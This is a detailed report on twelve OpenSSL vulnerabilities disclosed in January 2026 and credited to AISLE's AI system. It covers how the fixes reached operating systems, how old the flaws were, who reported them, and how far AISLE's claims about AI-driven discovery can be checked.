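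The credits don't show how much of AISLE's code is in the final versions. The patch files for the five fixes credited to AISLE each list an OpenSSL developer as the author (Kubec, Pocs, Ustinov, Dinh and Horman). These developers probably adapted AISLE's proposals. Ustinov's patch for compressed certificates, for example, mentions a proposal from Dulka and Fort.

### Why the FIPS modules were unaffected

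US federal agencies and many of their suppliers have to use cryptographic software that a laboratory has tested under the FIPS 140 standard. OpenSSL keeps the approved algorithms for encrypting, hashing and signing data in a separate module. A flaw in this module is awkward to fix, because a validation applies to a particular version of the module and the repaired version may need a new validation.

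Mráz reports that none of the twelve flaws affects the FIPS modules. In eleven, the faulty code is outside the module boundary, in parts of OpenSSL that read files and messages, manage connections or run commands. The twelfth is in OCB, which is not a FIPS-approved algorithm. For the three type confusions, the advisory omits 3.6 from its list of unaffected modules. This is probably an oversight, since the advisory's reason for ruling out the others also applies to 3.6.

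An organisation that uses the FIPS module still needs the January update. The overflow in CVE-2025-15467 happens when the ordinary library copies an over-long value from an encrypted CMS message, such as one received by a mail gateway. The library calls the module only for the cryptographic calculations. Ubuntu lists fixes for this flaw in both the standard package and the `openssl-fips` package for Ubuntu 24.04.

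### How the fixes reached operating systems

Most people get OpenSSL with their operating system and have to wait for that system's maintainers to supply a fix, but the wait was short for the main systems.

The developers of FreeBSD, an operating system used mostly on servers and network equipment, added the fixes to their code shortly after 19:14 UTC on 27 January, about four hours after Mráz first posted the advisory. The notice from FreeBSD (2026) followed at 22:29 UTC. It covers three FreeBSD versions, each with a different OpenSSL branch. FreeBSD 15.0 had all twelve flaws, 14.3 had eight and 13.5 had seven. FreeBSD 13.5 uses OpenSSL 1.1.1, a branch that OpenSSL itself fixed only for paying customers, but FreeBSD users received the fixes for free.

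Debian and Ubuntu also published their updates on 27 January. AlmaLinux is a free distribution that closely follows Red Hat's, and its notice, *ALSA-2026:1472* (2026), is dated 28 January. The notice links to Red Hat's corresponding update, so that update was out by then. It was the first of many from Red Hat, because the company maintains several versions of its system and other products that include OpenSSL. By October, the public record for CVE-2025-15467 linked to 26 Red Hat notices.

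Ubuntu 25.04 did not get a fix for the CMS flaw. Ubuntu's entry lists the package as needing a fix but ignored, because that release had reached end of life.

#### Backporting

Few of these updates moved users to the new OpenSSL releases. Distributors usually backport fixes, which means they add the code that repairs a flaw to the older version they already supply. OpenSSL's new releases also contained unrelated bug fixes, and a distributor that promises stability may want to avoid unnecessary changes.

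The table shows the first packages with a fix for CVE-2025-15467, according to Ubuntu, AlmaLinux and Debian's security tracker.

| System | Fixed package | OpenSSL's own fixed release |
|---|---|---|
| Debian 13 | `3.5.4-1~deb13u2` | 3.5.5 |
| Debian 12 | `3.0.18-1~deb12u2` | 3.0.19 |
| Ubuntu 25.10 | `3.5.3-1ubuntu3` | 3.5.5 |
| Ubuntu 24.04 | `3.0.13-0ubuntu3.7` | 3.0.19 |
| Ubuntu 22.04 | `3.0.2-0ubuntu1.21` | 3.0.19 |
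| AlmaLinux 10 | `3.5.1-7.el10_1.alma.1` | 3.5.5 |

The first part of each package number is the OpenSSL version that the distributor started from, and the rest counts the distributor's own changes. A fully updated Ubuntu 22.04 machine therefore still has OpenSSL 3.0.2, which looks 17 releases out of date. A security scanner that reads only the first part will wrongly report the machine as vulnerable. To check whether a system has the fix, an administrator has to compare the whole package number with the distributor's notice.

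Distributors do sometimes adopt newer releases later. Debian has since moved Debian 12 to OpenSSL 3.0.20 and Debian 13 to 3.5.6.

Programs that are already running remain unprotected after the package is installed, because they keep using the copy of the library they loaded at startup. FreeBSD's notice tells administrators to restart every service that uses OpenSSL or reboot the machine.

### Why bundled copies take longer

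Many programs share the operating system's copy of OpenSSL, so one update fixes them all. Others include their own copy, which a system update doesn't fix. Their developers first have to find out whether that copy has the flaw and whether the program ever runs the faulty code.

Ubuntu fixed its main OpenSSL package for Ubuntu 24.04 on the day of the advisory, but the release's package for EDK2, an open-source kit for building firmware, includes a separate copy of OpenSSL 3.0.9. In September 2026, Ubuntu still listed that package as needing evaluation for CVE-2025-15467. The EDK2 package in Ubuntu 25.10 includes OpenSSL 3.4.0, and that release reached the end of its life before anyone had finished the assessment. The EDK2 package in Ubuntu 22.04 includes OpenSSL 1.1.1, which does not have this flaw.

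Fedora, a Linux distribution sponsored by Red Hat, had a similar delay. Del Bello (2026), in *[Minor Incident] CVE-2025-15467 edk2*, opened a report for Fedora's package on 27 January and left its maintainers to determine whether the flaw affected the package. The report was still marked "NEW" in May.

The delay may have done little harm. As Obenour noted on the mailing list, EDK2 uses the PKCS#7 functions, which CVE-2025-15467 does not affect. If EDK2 never decrypts CMS messages, an attacker cannot trigger the flaw there. The type confusion in PKCS#7 signatures, CVE-2026-22796, is more relevant to EDK2, but it only causes a crash.

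Owners of network appliances have even less control because they usually cannot replace a library inside the device and have to wait for the manufacturer. Fortinet's *OpenSSL CVE-2025-15467* (2026), first issued on 30 January, lists 49 affected versions of three products: FortiAP wireless access points, FortiClient for Windows, and FortiNAC-F, which controls which devices may join a network. In the machine-readable edition of 13 March, the solutions field contains only "None". Fortinet may not have filled it in, but a customer relying on that edition would not know which version to install.

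Siemens, which also uses OpenSSL in its products, had fixed some of those products by October. The public record for CVE-2025-15467 lists a fixed release for version 9 of Desigo CC, Siemens's building-management software, but lists every release of versions 7 and 8 as affected.

### Libraries derived from OpenSSL

Google's BoringSSL and the OpenBSD project's LibreSSL both split from OpenSSL in 2014. Five of the twelve flaws, including both stack overflows, are absent even from OpenSSL 1.1.1, which came out in 2018, so neither project can have inherited them at the split. The other seven are in older code that either project might have kept.

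LibreSSL had at least one of the seven vulnerabilities, the missing NULL check in PKCS#12 decryption (CVE-2025-69421). Its developers also added a type check to their PKCS#12 parser, which suggests that LibreSSL had CVE-2026-22795 or a closely related error.

BoringSSL has none of the type confusions, partly because its developers had already removed much of the affected code. A forum commenter wrote that none of the twelve flaws applied to BoringSSL, but this is unconfirmed, though plausible.

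Amazon's AWS-LC combines code from BoringSSL and OpenSSL, so it may contain OpenSSL code that BoringSSL's developers removed. Their findings therefore may not apply to AWS-LC.

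## How long the flaws had been in the code

When OpenSSL published the fixes in January 2026, the newest of the twelve flaws had been in released versions for less than ten months and the oldest for about 27 years. The two flaws rated above Low severity were less than five years old.

### From SSLeay to OpenSSL

In the mid-1990s Netscape, which made the leading web browser, designed a protocol called SSL (Secure Sockets Layer) to encrypt traffic between browsers and websites. Addresses beginning with "https" used it. TLS later replaced SSL, but OpenSSL's name still refers to the older protocol.

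Eric Young, a programmer in Australia, began writing his own implementation of Netscape's SSL protocol in 1995. He called it SSLeay, after the protocol and his initials. In *pk7_doit.c*, one of its source files, Young wrote that the software conformed to SSL and that anyone could use it for free, even commercially, under certain conditions.

In late 1998 Young and his collaborator Tim Hudson left for RSA Security, and volunteers continued developing their code, according to HackingPassion's *AI Finds 12 OpenSSL Vulnerabilities Including a 27-Year-Old Bug* (2026). OpenSSL's commit history, the dated record of changes to its code, shows that Ralf Engelschall imported three old versions of SSLeay within about eight minutes on 21 December 1998. The new project appears as "OpenTLS" in a message from the next day. HackingPassion dates the first OpenSSL release to 23 December.

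### Checking the claim about 1998 to 2000

AISLE's *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* dates three of the flaws to between 1998 and 2000. It names only one of them, CVE-2026-22796, the type confusion in PKCS#7 signature verification, and traces it to SSLeay. It gives no evidence for the dates.

OpenSSL's list of affected versions is consistent with the claim. Exactly three of the flaws go back to version 1.0.2: CVE-2026-22796, CVE-2025-68160 in the line-buffering filter, and CVE-2025-69421 in PKCS#12 decryption. But 1.0.2 came out in January 2015, so the list shows only that these flaws are at least 11 years old. The commit history gives earlier dates for two of them.

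#### CVE-2026-22796: probably from SSLeay

The faulty function, `PKCS7_digest_from_attributes()`, is in `pk7_doit.c`. That file was already in SSLeay 0.8.1b, the oldest of the three versions Engelschall imported, but the function may be slightly newer.

According to OpenBSD's manual page *PKCS7_add_attribute*, several related functions for signed attributes first appeared in OpenSSL 0.9.1. The faulty function reads one of these attributes, so it was probably added with them. OpenSSL 0.9.1 was the project's first release and started from SSLeay 0.9.1b. Engelschall (1998), in *Import of old SSLeay release*, lists `pk7_doit.c` among the 501 files that changed when he imported that version. The only other change to the file before the first release was a clean-up the next day, which is much less likely to have added new functions.

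AISLE is therefore probably right about SSLeay. However, Engelschall labelled 0.9.1b "unreleased", so most users would have first received the function in OpenSSL.

Some doubt remains about when the error was introduced, because the commit messages describe changes to the file without showing each line. OpenSSL's developers changed `pk7_doit.c` 25 times in 1999 alone. One change in March fixed signature checks that could fail if a message's attributes were in a different order, and it may have altered the faulty function. Even if that change introduced the error, the flaw was almost 27 years old when OpenSSL fixed it.

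#### CVE-2025-68160: from September 2000

Levitte (2000) added the line-buffering filter on 20 September 2000 to solve a problem on VMS, which can store each piece of output as a separate record. A program that wrote half a line at a time could produce a file with every line split in two. Buffering whole lines prevented this.

OpenSSL was about to publish version 0.9.6, and Levitte limited the filter to VMS so that it could not break anything on other systems. The file's history lists only two more changes up to January 2015, one that disabled some debugging code and one that automatically reformatted the file. Neither is likely to have removed a size check, so the flaw in 1.0.2 almost certainly dates from the original version.

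Most users were exposed for a much shorter time, though. According to a note of 30 March 2016 in OpenSSL's history, only VMS was using the filter, and every build would include it from then on. Copies of OpenSSL for Linux or Windows therefore apparently did not contain the faulty code before version 1.1.0, released in August 2016.

#### CVE-2025-69421: at least 11 years old

The evidence of age is weakest for the missing NULL check in PKCS#12 decryption. The flaw is in OpenSSL 1.0.2. It was also in LibreSSL, which split from OpenSSL in 2014, so the flaw probably predates the split.

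If AISLE's three old flaws are the three that affect 1.0.2, CVE-2025-69421 must also date from between 1998 and 2000. AISLE does not confirm this. In its list of the twelve, AISLE says that the other two affect code back to 1.0.2 but does not say so for this one.

### Dates for all twelve flaws

The table shows the first release known or likely to have contained each flaw, and the flaw's age on 27 January 2026. Most of the dates come from comparing the affected and unaffected versions in the advisory.

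| Flaw | First release with the flaw | Age | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-22796 (PKCS#7 signatures) | 0.9.1, December 1998 | 27 years | Inferred from commit history |
| CVE-2025-68160 (line-buffering filter) | 0.9.6, September 2000 | 25 years | File date documented, flaw's date inferred |
| CVE-2025-69421 (PKCS#12 decryption) | 1.0.2, January 2015, or earlier | At least 11 years | Presence in 1.0.2 documented, origin unknown |
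| CVE-2025-69418 (OCB encryption) | 1.1.0, August 2016, or 1.1.1, September 2018 | 7 to 9 years | Inferred from affected versions |
| CVE-2025-69419 (PKCS#12 friendly names) | 1.1.0 or 1.1.1 | 7 to 9 years | Inferred from affected versions |
| CVE-2025-69420 (timestamp responses) | 1.1.0 or 1.1.1 | 7 to 9 years | Inferred from affected versions |
| CVE-2026-22795 (PKCS#12 attributes) | 1.1.0 or 1.1.1 | 7 to 9 years | Inferred from affected versions, but doubtful |
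| CVE-2025-15467 (encrypted CMS messages) | 3.0, September 2021 | 4 years | Inferred from affected versions |
| CVE-2025-66199 (compressed certificates) | Probably 3.2, November 2023 | 2 years | Inferred from affected versions and the feature's arrival |
| CVE-2025-15468 (QUIC cipher lookup) | 3.2, November 2023 | 2 years | Documented: came with QUIC |
| CVE-2025-11187 (PKCS#12 integrity check) | 3.4, October 2024 | 15 months | Documented: earlier versions lack PBMAC1 |
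| CVE-2025-15469 (`openssl dgst`) | 3.5, April 2025 | Under 10 months | Inferred from affected versions |

Mráz ties only two of the flaws to particular features, one to QUIC and the other to PBMAC1. Each of the others appeared after the last unaffected version and no later than the first affected one. The four flaws that are in 1.1.1 but not 1.0.2 could have first appeared in either 1.1.0 or 1.1.1, because the advisory does not cover 1.1.0. It does not cover 3.1 or 3.2 either, but CVE-2025-66199, a flaw in certificate compression, probably dates from 3.2, which introduced that feature.

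The date for CVE-2026-22795 may be wrong, because LibreSSL seems to have had the same error or a very similar one. If LibreSSL's developers inherited the error when they forked OpenSSL in 2014, it should also be in OpenSSL 1.0.2, which the advisory lists as unaffected. LibreSSL's error may have been a different one, or its developers may have copied the code later. OpenSSL's developers may also have missed the flaw in 1.0.2, in which case it is older than the table shows.

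Five of the twelve flaws first appeared in OpenSSL 3.0 or later. AISLE reported the PBMAC1 overflow less than 11 months after the feature's first release, and the `openssl dgst` flaw after about eight months.

### The High-rated flaw is not from 1998

Only two of the twelve flaws came with a warning about possible code execution, and neither had been in the code since 1998. Some accounts confuse the most serious flaw with the oldest. Parsers VC's *AI Revolutionizes Cybersecurity*, for example, says a severe flaw that lets attackers run malicious code had been there since 1998.

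The High-rated flaw, CVE-2025-15467, cannot have been in the code continuously since the 1990s, because OpenSSL 1.1.1 and 1.0.2 do not have it. CVE-2025-11187 dates from 2024 at the earliest, because it needs a feature introduced that year.

The mistake is easy to make because AISLE's posts put the two facts close together. In *What AI Security Research Looks Like When It Works*, Fort describes CVE-2025-15467 and then immediately says that three of the bugs date from 1998 to 2000. HackingPassion makes a smaller error in counting the old flaws. It describes CVE-2026-22796 and then counts "three other vulnerabilities" from the same period, which would make four, but AISLE's total of three includes CVE-2026-22796.

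### How much scrutiny the code had received

After Heartbleed in 2014, many more people began looking for flaws in OpenSSL. Fort writes that the code has been "fuzzed for millions of CPU-hours" and that teams including Google's have audited it for more than two decades. He gives no source for the figure and names none of the audits.

The total is plausible for such a widely used library, but it does not show how thoroughly any particular function was tested. A fuzzer can only find errors in code that its test program runs, so fuzzing TLS handshakes for a thousand hours does not test the line-buffering filter.

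The history of `pk7_doit.c` gives a better idea of how closely people had looked at one of the faulty files. By May 2002, one branch of OpenSSL had recorded 45 changes to it, including the SSLeay imports. Stephen Henson, who made many of the early repairs, wrote in May 1999 that the code "was broken to begin with", so his largely untested changes could hardly make matters worse. In February 2001 he stopped `PKCS7_verify()`, which checks signatures, from crashing on unknown types of public key.

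In 2015, the year after Heartbleed, OpenSSL's developers fixed two NULL pointer errors in the PKCS#7 code. Michal Zalewski, a security researcher at Google, had reported the first, CVE-2015-0289, which messages with missing content could trigger. The fix, recorded in OpenSSL's *pk7_doit*, corrected the functions that handle untrusted data, but the developers noted that correcting all the low-level functions "requires further work". Emilia Käsper fixed the second, CVE-2015-1790, in June, and Matt Caswell later improved error handling in `pk7_doit.c`, according to OpenSSL's commit history.

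These repairs came very close to CVE-2026-22796. Zalewski and Käsper dealt with missing data, while the remaining flaw involved data of the wrong type. The function already handled a missing hash correctly, so a reviewer looking for missing values could have found nothing wrong with it.

The flaw in the line-buffering filter was also missed during a fix to the filter. In February 2018, *master update* (Levitte, 2018) made OpenSSL's test tools use the filter on VMS, where their output had been appearing with one character on each line. This exposed another bug, which could make the filter fail if a line break came just after the part of the text it had been told to write. Levitte fixed that bug, but the missing size check remained for almost eight more years.

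OSS-Fuzz-Gen, a Google project that uses language models to write fuzzing programs, also found an old flaw in OpenSSL. The flaw, CVE-2024-9143, was in the low-level elliptic-curve functions and could cause reads or writes outside allocated memory. OpenSSL disclosed it in October 2024 and lists version 1.0.2 as affected, so it had been in the code for more than nine years.

Old flaws remained in the code after the January release. Between April and June 2026, OpenSSL published eight more that affect 1.0.2. One is CVE-2026-45447, the High-rated memory error in `PKCS7_verify()`, a function Henson had repaired in 2001. This serious flaw had been in OpenSSL for more than 11 years, longer than CVE-2025-15467 had.

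### Why particular flaws were easy to miss

The advisory and the commit history explain quite well why ordinary use did not expose several of the flaws. They do not describe what earlier auditors examined, so any explanation of why an auditor missed a flaw involves some guesswork.

Few people ran the line-buffering filter. The code was not present on Linux until 2016, so a fuzzer running there could not have tested it earlier. Even after that, a test had to include a short write to expose the flaw, and short writes are rare when a program writes to an ordinary file.

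Two other flaws were hidden because most programs use a different code path. OCB tests through EVP, OpenSSL's general interface, would have given the right answer. Tests that opened PKCS#12 files with the usual function, `PKCS12_parse()`, would never have run the faulty conversion of friendly names.

A valid file never triggers a type confusion. To expose CVE-2026-22796, a test has to verify the signature on a malformed message, not just read the message. A fuzzer that changes bytes at random will usually damage some other part of the message, and OpenSSL will reject it before reaching the faulty line. This is probably part of why the flaw went unnoticed, although nobody has published a test that confirms it.

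The `openssl dgst` flaw affected only unusually large files, those over 16 MB, and didn't cause a crash. Small files are faster and more convenient to test with, and the command signed them correctly.

AISLE's more general explanation is that human reviewers have limited time and attention and cannot examine every path through so much code. This is reasonable, but AISLE gives no measurements of how long anyone spent reviewing the faulty functions. A commenter on AISLE's post suggested that OpenSSL's code is in poor condition and that this helps an automated reader, which does not tire, more than a human. Henson's 1999 remark supports the claim about poor condition for the early PKCS#7 code, but it is weak evidence about the library today.

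### Whether anyone knew about the flaws earlier

AISLE calls the oldest flaws "undetected", but the public record can only show that nobody had reported them to OpenSSL. Someone may have found one and kept it secret, or noticed a crash without recognising a security problem.

The security writer Bruce Schneier quoted AISLE's claims in a blog post, *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026). In the comments, one reader suggested, without offering evidence, that Google had found the bugs, hidden them and told US intelligence agencies. Another, also without evidence, implied that some of the flaws were deliberate and had served the National Security Agency.

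The available evidence weakly suggests that Google did not already know about the type confusions. Zalewski reported a flaw in the same PKCS#7 file in 2015, and OpenSSL published it. BoringSSL's developers also searched their code for type confusions after the January advisory, which they would have had less reason to do if Google had already known about them.

Most of the flaws would also be of little use for spying, since they can only crash a program or use up its memory. The line-buffering filter was added for an ordinary reason. Levitte explained publicly in 2000 why VMS needed it.

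A reader commenting on AISLE's post noted that whoever wrote some faulty code had used a Huawei email address. The reader asked whether a government might have been involved, but acknowledged that it could have been an honest mistake. The comment is about CVE-2025-9231, a flaw in OpenSSL's implementation of a Chinese signature algorithm that was fixed in September 2025, and is unrelated to the twelve flaws from January.

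## Who found the flaws and what is known of how

OpenSSL's records show who reported each of the twelve flaws and when, but not how AISLE's researchers found them. AISLE says its AI system discovered the flaws, but the company sells that system and has published little about it.

### Report dates and credits

The table shows the dates and names that Mráz gives in the advisory, with the number of days until OpenSSL published the flaws on 27 January 2026.

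| Reported | Flaw | Reported by | Days until publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2025 | CVE-2025-11187 (PKCS#12 integrity check) | Stanislav Fort | 138 |
| 8 November 2025 | CVE-2025-66199 (compressed certificates) | Tomas Dulka, Stanislav Fort | 80 |
| 1 December 2025 | CVE-2025-68160 (line-buffering filter) | Petr Šimeček, Stanislav Fort | 57 |
| 13 December 2025 | CVE-2025-15468 (QUIC cipher lookup), CVE-2025-15469 (`openssl dgst`) | Stanislav Fort | 45 |
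| 14 December 2025 | CVE-2025-15467 (encrypted CMS messages) | Stanislav Fort | 44 |
| 16 December 2025 | CVE-2025-69418 (OCB encryption), CVE-2025-69419 (PKCS#12 friendly names) | Stanislav Fort | 42 |
| 16 December 2025 | CVE-2025-69420 (timestamp responses) | Luigino Camastra | 42 |
| 21 December 2025 | CVE-2025-69421 (PKCS#12 decryption) | Luigino Camastra | 37 |
| 8 January 2026 | CVE-2026-22795 (PKCS#12 attributes), CVE-2026-22796 (PKCS#7 signatures) | Luigino Camastra | 19 |

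Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, reported eight of the flaws, alone or with a colleague, and Camastra reported the other four. Seven of the twelve reports reached OpenSSL within nine days in December.

CVE-2025-11187 took far longer to fix than the rest. OpenSSL's previous security release came out on 30 September, 19 days after Fort reported the flaw, but did not include a fix. Fort and Šimeček sent a follow-up report on 21 November. OpenSSL also received reports of the last two flaws 19 days before a release, and fixed both in time, though these needed only short type checks. Mráz does not explain the delay with CVE-2025-11187. AISLE waited well beyond the 90 days that Fort describes as the industry's standard limit for keeping a flaw secret.

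### The claim of twelve out of twelve

The claim is correct about the count, since OpenSSL credits AISLE's researchers with reporting every flaw in the release. In a statement that AISLE published, Mráz also described the issues as "all disclosed to us by AISLE".

Hamza, a researcher at Metadust, independently reported one of the flaws, CVE-2025-11187, on 14 October 2025, 33 days after Fort. Fort congratulated Hamza on "representing humanity", but the advisory does not show whether Hamza also used AI. The second report meant that other people, possibly including attackers, could also have found the flaw during the 105 days between Hamza's report and OpenSSL's publication of a fix.

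OpenSSL also credits Jan Lübbe, not AISLE, with finding the wider scope of CVE-2025-15467.

Fort called the 100% share "historically unprecedented" (quoted in Underhill, 2026, *OpenSSL Vulnerabilities Cause Risk of Remote Code Execution*). The share depends partly on which reports OpenSSL happened to publish together. Frank Buss reported another flaw on 30 January, three days after the release, according to OpenSSL's June 2026 advisory. If he had reported it a few weeks earlier, AISLE's share might have been twelve out of thirteen.

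AISLE did not find every flaw in the code. In April 2026, Thai Duong of Calif.io, working with the AI developer Anthropic and its model Claude, reported CVE-2026-45447, a High-rated flaw in PKCS#7 signature verification that was already in the code when AISLE began its search.

### What rests on AISLE's word

OpenSSL's January credits name people and their employer but do not mention AI, while some later credits do. In June, OpenSSL credited Duong "in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research". In August, Mráz (2026), in *OpenSSL Security Advisory [25th August 2026]*, credited two reports to Filipe Casal of the security company Trail of Bits "in collaboration with OpenAI", the developer of ChatGPT. Mráz and Matt Caswell, executive director of the OpenSSL Foundation, praised AISLE's work on the January flaws, but neither said in those statements how AISLE had found them.

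Fort writes in AISLE's post of 27 January that people choose the targets, oversee the system and improve it, but "don't perform the vulnerability discovery". According to the post, the system finds and sorts the flaws, and writes and checks patches. For prominent projects, people also review the fixes and reports before AISLE sends them, although Fort says these reviews rarely change anything.

It is hard to tell from this how much the people contributed, because "improving" the system could include a lot of expert work. In a related comment on the post, a reader wrote that bug-finding tools in academic research often look as if their designers already suspected which bugs were there, and asked Fort which of the system's findings had surprised him.

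AISLE's account is plausible, partly because OpenSSL's developers have seen the system used on other code. AISLE runs it on pull requests, which are proposed changes that developers review before accepting. According to Fort, Mráz asked it to check a new cipher implementation, and it reported six possible problems, including an out-of-bounds write. This suggests that the system can find errors of the same kind as the twelve flaws, though it doesn't prove that it found them without help.

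AISLE's posts about OpenSSL leave out several things that an outsider would need in order to judge the system's performance:

- the AI models it uses
- the cost of the search, in money or computing time
- the number of suspected flaws that AISLE discarded or OpenSSL rejected
- the hours that people spent on reviewing results and improving the system

The missing number of rejected reports is especially important because a tool that finds twelve real flaws is much more useful if it raises a handful of false alarms than if it raises a thousand. The nearest first-hand figures concern curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Fort writes that AISLE reported more than 30 issues to curl's security team in addition to its first few, and that most were genuine security problems, but he does not give the exact number that were not.

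AISLE also reported OpenSSL bugs that never received a CVE because the developers fixed them before the faulty code appeared in a release. The company's announcement counts six of these, while Fort's post of the same day lists four, and neither explains the difference. In one of the four, a command did not always set the right permissions on private key files.

AISLE has a commercial interest in how people see these results. Its announcement invites readers to try the product on their own code, and Fort writes in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* (April 2026) that the same system "is available as a product". Anyone can check the flaws by examining OpenSSL's patches, but the claim that an AI system found them with little human help depends on AISLE's word.

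### How people have interpreted the result

Fort argues that acceptance by maintainers is a demanding test. He writes that AISLE knew of no reliable benchmark that was difficult enough, so it tried its system on real software. OpenSSL's maintainers have little time and fix many reported bugs without assigning a CVE. Fort considers it "as close to ground truth as security research gets" when they accept a report, patch the code and credit the finder.

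The list of accepted reports is good evidence that the flaws were real. It is less useful for measuring how well AISLE's system works, because it leaves out false alarms and the flaws the system missed.

Others wondered whether OpenSSL was an easy target. A commenter on Fort's post called it "a somewhat special case" because of the poor state of its code. If that is right, the result may not carry over to better-written software, though it would still matter to the many people who use OpenSSL.

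The same commenter found AISLE's work on curl more impressive. AISLE had received five CVEs there, including three of the six fixed in curl's 8 January 2026 release. Fort also reports more than 100 CVEs across over 30 projects by early 2026, including the Linux kernel and Firefox. AISLE's approach clearly worked beyond OpenSSL, though these totals do not show how much effort each project took.

Daniel Stenberg, curl's creator and lead developer, has received both good and bad AI-assisted reports. In July 2025 he estimated that about 20% of submissions to curl's bug bounty, which paid for valid reports, were worthless AI-generated text, or "slop". Only 5% of that year's submissions had turned out to be real vulnerabilities. On 26 January 2026, the day before OpenSSL's release, he announced that the bounty would end. It had paid more than $90,000 for 81 vulnerabilities since 2019.

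A day later Stenberg wrote on LinkedIn that he was "a little amazed" by how many OpenSSL flaws AISLE had reported, and cited them as an example of what AI can do "when used for good". He had also credited AISLE and a similar company, ZeroPath, with reports that led to several hundred bug fixes in curl. These remarks come from Fort's posts, and Fort had good reason to choose favourable ones. But Stenberg has been one of the best-known critics of AI-generated bug reports, which makes his praise somewhat more credible.

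Schneier agreed with Fort that the release showed AI security research working, but expected "both offense and defense" to use the capability. His readers disagreed about who would gain more. One argued that attackers have the advantage because they can concentrate on a single flaw, while defenders have to look for all of them. Another thought defenders would benefit, since a flaw is of little use to attackers once it is fixed. A third pointed out that many attacks happen between the release of a patch and its installation.

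Fort believes that defenders will end up with the advantage, because finding flaws was always the hard part and repairs are easier to scale up. He is not certain, and warns that even good reports create work for maintainers, who must verify each problem, prepare the patch and coordinate its release. If the number of reports grows much faster than the number of maintainers, he writes, the result could be burnout instead of better security.

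The January flaws offer some support for both sides, since fixes reached the main Linux distributions quickly but attack code appeared almost as fast.

### AISLE's other OpenSSL flaws

AISLE had found three OpenSSL flaws before the January release. Fort (2025) reports in *AISLE Discovers Three of the Four OpenSSL Vulnerabilities of 2025!* that AISLE found them between 9 and 16 August 2025. The first, CVE-2025-9230, could cause an out-of-bounds write when a program decrypted a password-protected CMS message. The second could in theory reveal a private key through tiny differences in calculation time on some ARM processors, and the third could crash a program that used OpenSSL's HTTP client. OpenSSL (2025) published its advisory on 30 September.

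"The four" in the title of Fort's post are all the OpenSSL flaws that had received 2025 identifiers by late October. His later posts instead describe them as the flaws in a single autumn release. Ten of the January flaws also have 2025 identifiers, so Fort credits AISLE with 13 of the 14 for that year.

On 7 April 2026, OpenSSL disclosed seven more flaws. AISLE had reported five of them, all rated Low. Other researchers had independently reported at least three of those five.

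One of the shared discoveries was CVE-2026-28386, an out-of-bounds read in an encryption routine for certain processors. AISLE reported it on 6 January, and Alex Gaynor of Anthropic reported it 63 days later, on 10 March. Fort takes this as a sign that the system built around an AI model matters more than the model itself, since Anthropic has access to some of the most capable models. The comparison is weak because Fort does not say when Anthropic began examining that code. He acknowledges that one shared discovery cannot support sweeping conclusions.

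Fort also writes that OpenSSL's advisory names AISLE as the author of the fix. OpenSSL's list of vulnerabilities credits the fix to Fort, his colleague Pavel Kohout and Gaynor.

### Whether the supply of flaws is shrinking

There is no sign yet that OpenSSL is running out of flaws. The table shows the main security releases of 2026. The figures for late September come from the SIOS Security Blog, a Japanese site that tracks flaws in open-source software, and those for December come from Linuxiac's *OpenSSL 4.1.1 Released with Fixes for 16 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026).

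| Release | Flaws | High | Moderate | Low | Reported by AISLE | Reported independently more than once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 12 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 12 | 1 |
| 7 April | 7 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 5 | At least 3 |
| 9 June | 18 | 1 | 5 | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| 25 August | 9 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Late September | 14 | 1 | 1 | 12 | Unclear | Unclear |
| 1 December | 16 | 0 | 3 | 13 | Unclear | Unclear |

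These releases fixed 76 flaws, compared with the four that had received 2025 identifiers by October 2025. The number per release varies, but the last two releases each fixed more flaws than the January release.

AISLE's share fell sharply after April, partly because many more people were searching. Gaynor alone received full or shared credit for seven of the 18 flaws in June, and the August credits include Amazon Web Services, Red Hat and several independent researchers. AISLE may also have moved its effort to other software. Its announcements between July and September 2026 cover flaws in database software, the video library FFmpeg and the network analyser Wireshark.

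More searchers will find more flaws even if the total is falling, so a growing number of reports does not mean that the code is getting worse. But two of the flaws discovered later were in code very close to the January flaws, and both were already present in January.

The first was in PBMAC1, the method for checking PKCS#12 files that was also involved in CVE-2025-11187. OpenSSL's January patch rejected keys too long for the buffer but still accepted a one-byte key. OpenSSL disclosed this as CVE-2026-34181 in June, because such a short key gives a forged file a 1 in 256 chance of passing the check. Pavol Žáčik of Red Hat reported it in March, and Gaynor reported it independently in April.

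The second was another type confusion. OpenSSL had fixed three in January, and Beck had looked for more. In August Mráz announced CVE-2026-63076, a flaw in the code for a protocol that programs use to request and manage certificates. The code checked that a value was present but not that it had the right ASN.1 type, the same mistake as in January. An attacker could use the flaw to crash a server that accepted such requests.

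New code and incomplete fixes also introduce flaws. One flaw in the June release and one in the September release affect only OpenSSL 4.0, a branch that did not exist in January. One of four Low-rated flaws that OpenSSL announced on 24 November resulted from an incomplete fix from September, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenSSLに脆弱性4件 QUICなどでサービス停止のおそれ、修正版は12月1日* (2026).

Serious flaws in old code have also continued to appear. The High-rated flaw in the September release is in DTLS, the variant of TLS for connections that may lose or reorder data. It can crash a program or leak parts of its memory, according to The Hacker News' *OpenSSL Fixes High-Severity DTLS Flaw That Can Leak Heap Memory Unencrypted* (2026), which reports no attacks. SIOS lists 1.0.2 among the affected versions, so the flaw was already more than a decade old when OpenSSL published the twelve in January, but neither AISLE nor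 anyone else had reported it by then.

Separate teams increasingly reported the same flaws during 2026. In January, one flaw in twelve had more than one independent reporter, compared with one in three in June and four in nine in August. If teams keep finding the same flaws, there are probably fewer left of the kind they can all find. But part of the increase must come from the larger number of searchers, and flaws that are easy to find will naturally be reported more than once. The figures therefore suggest at most that the easier flaws are becoming scarcer, and do not show how many harder ones remain.
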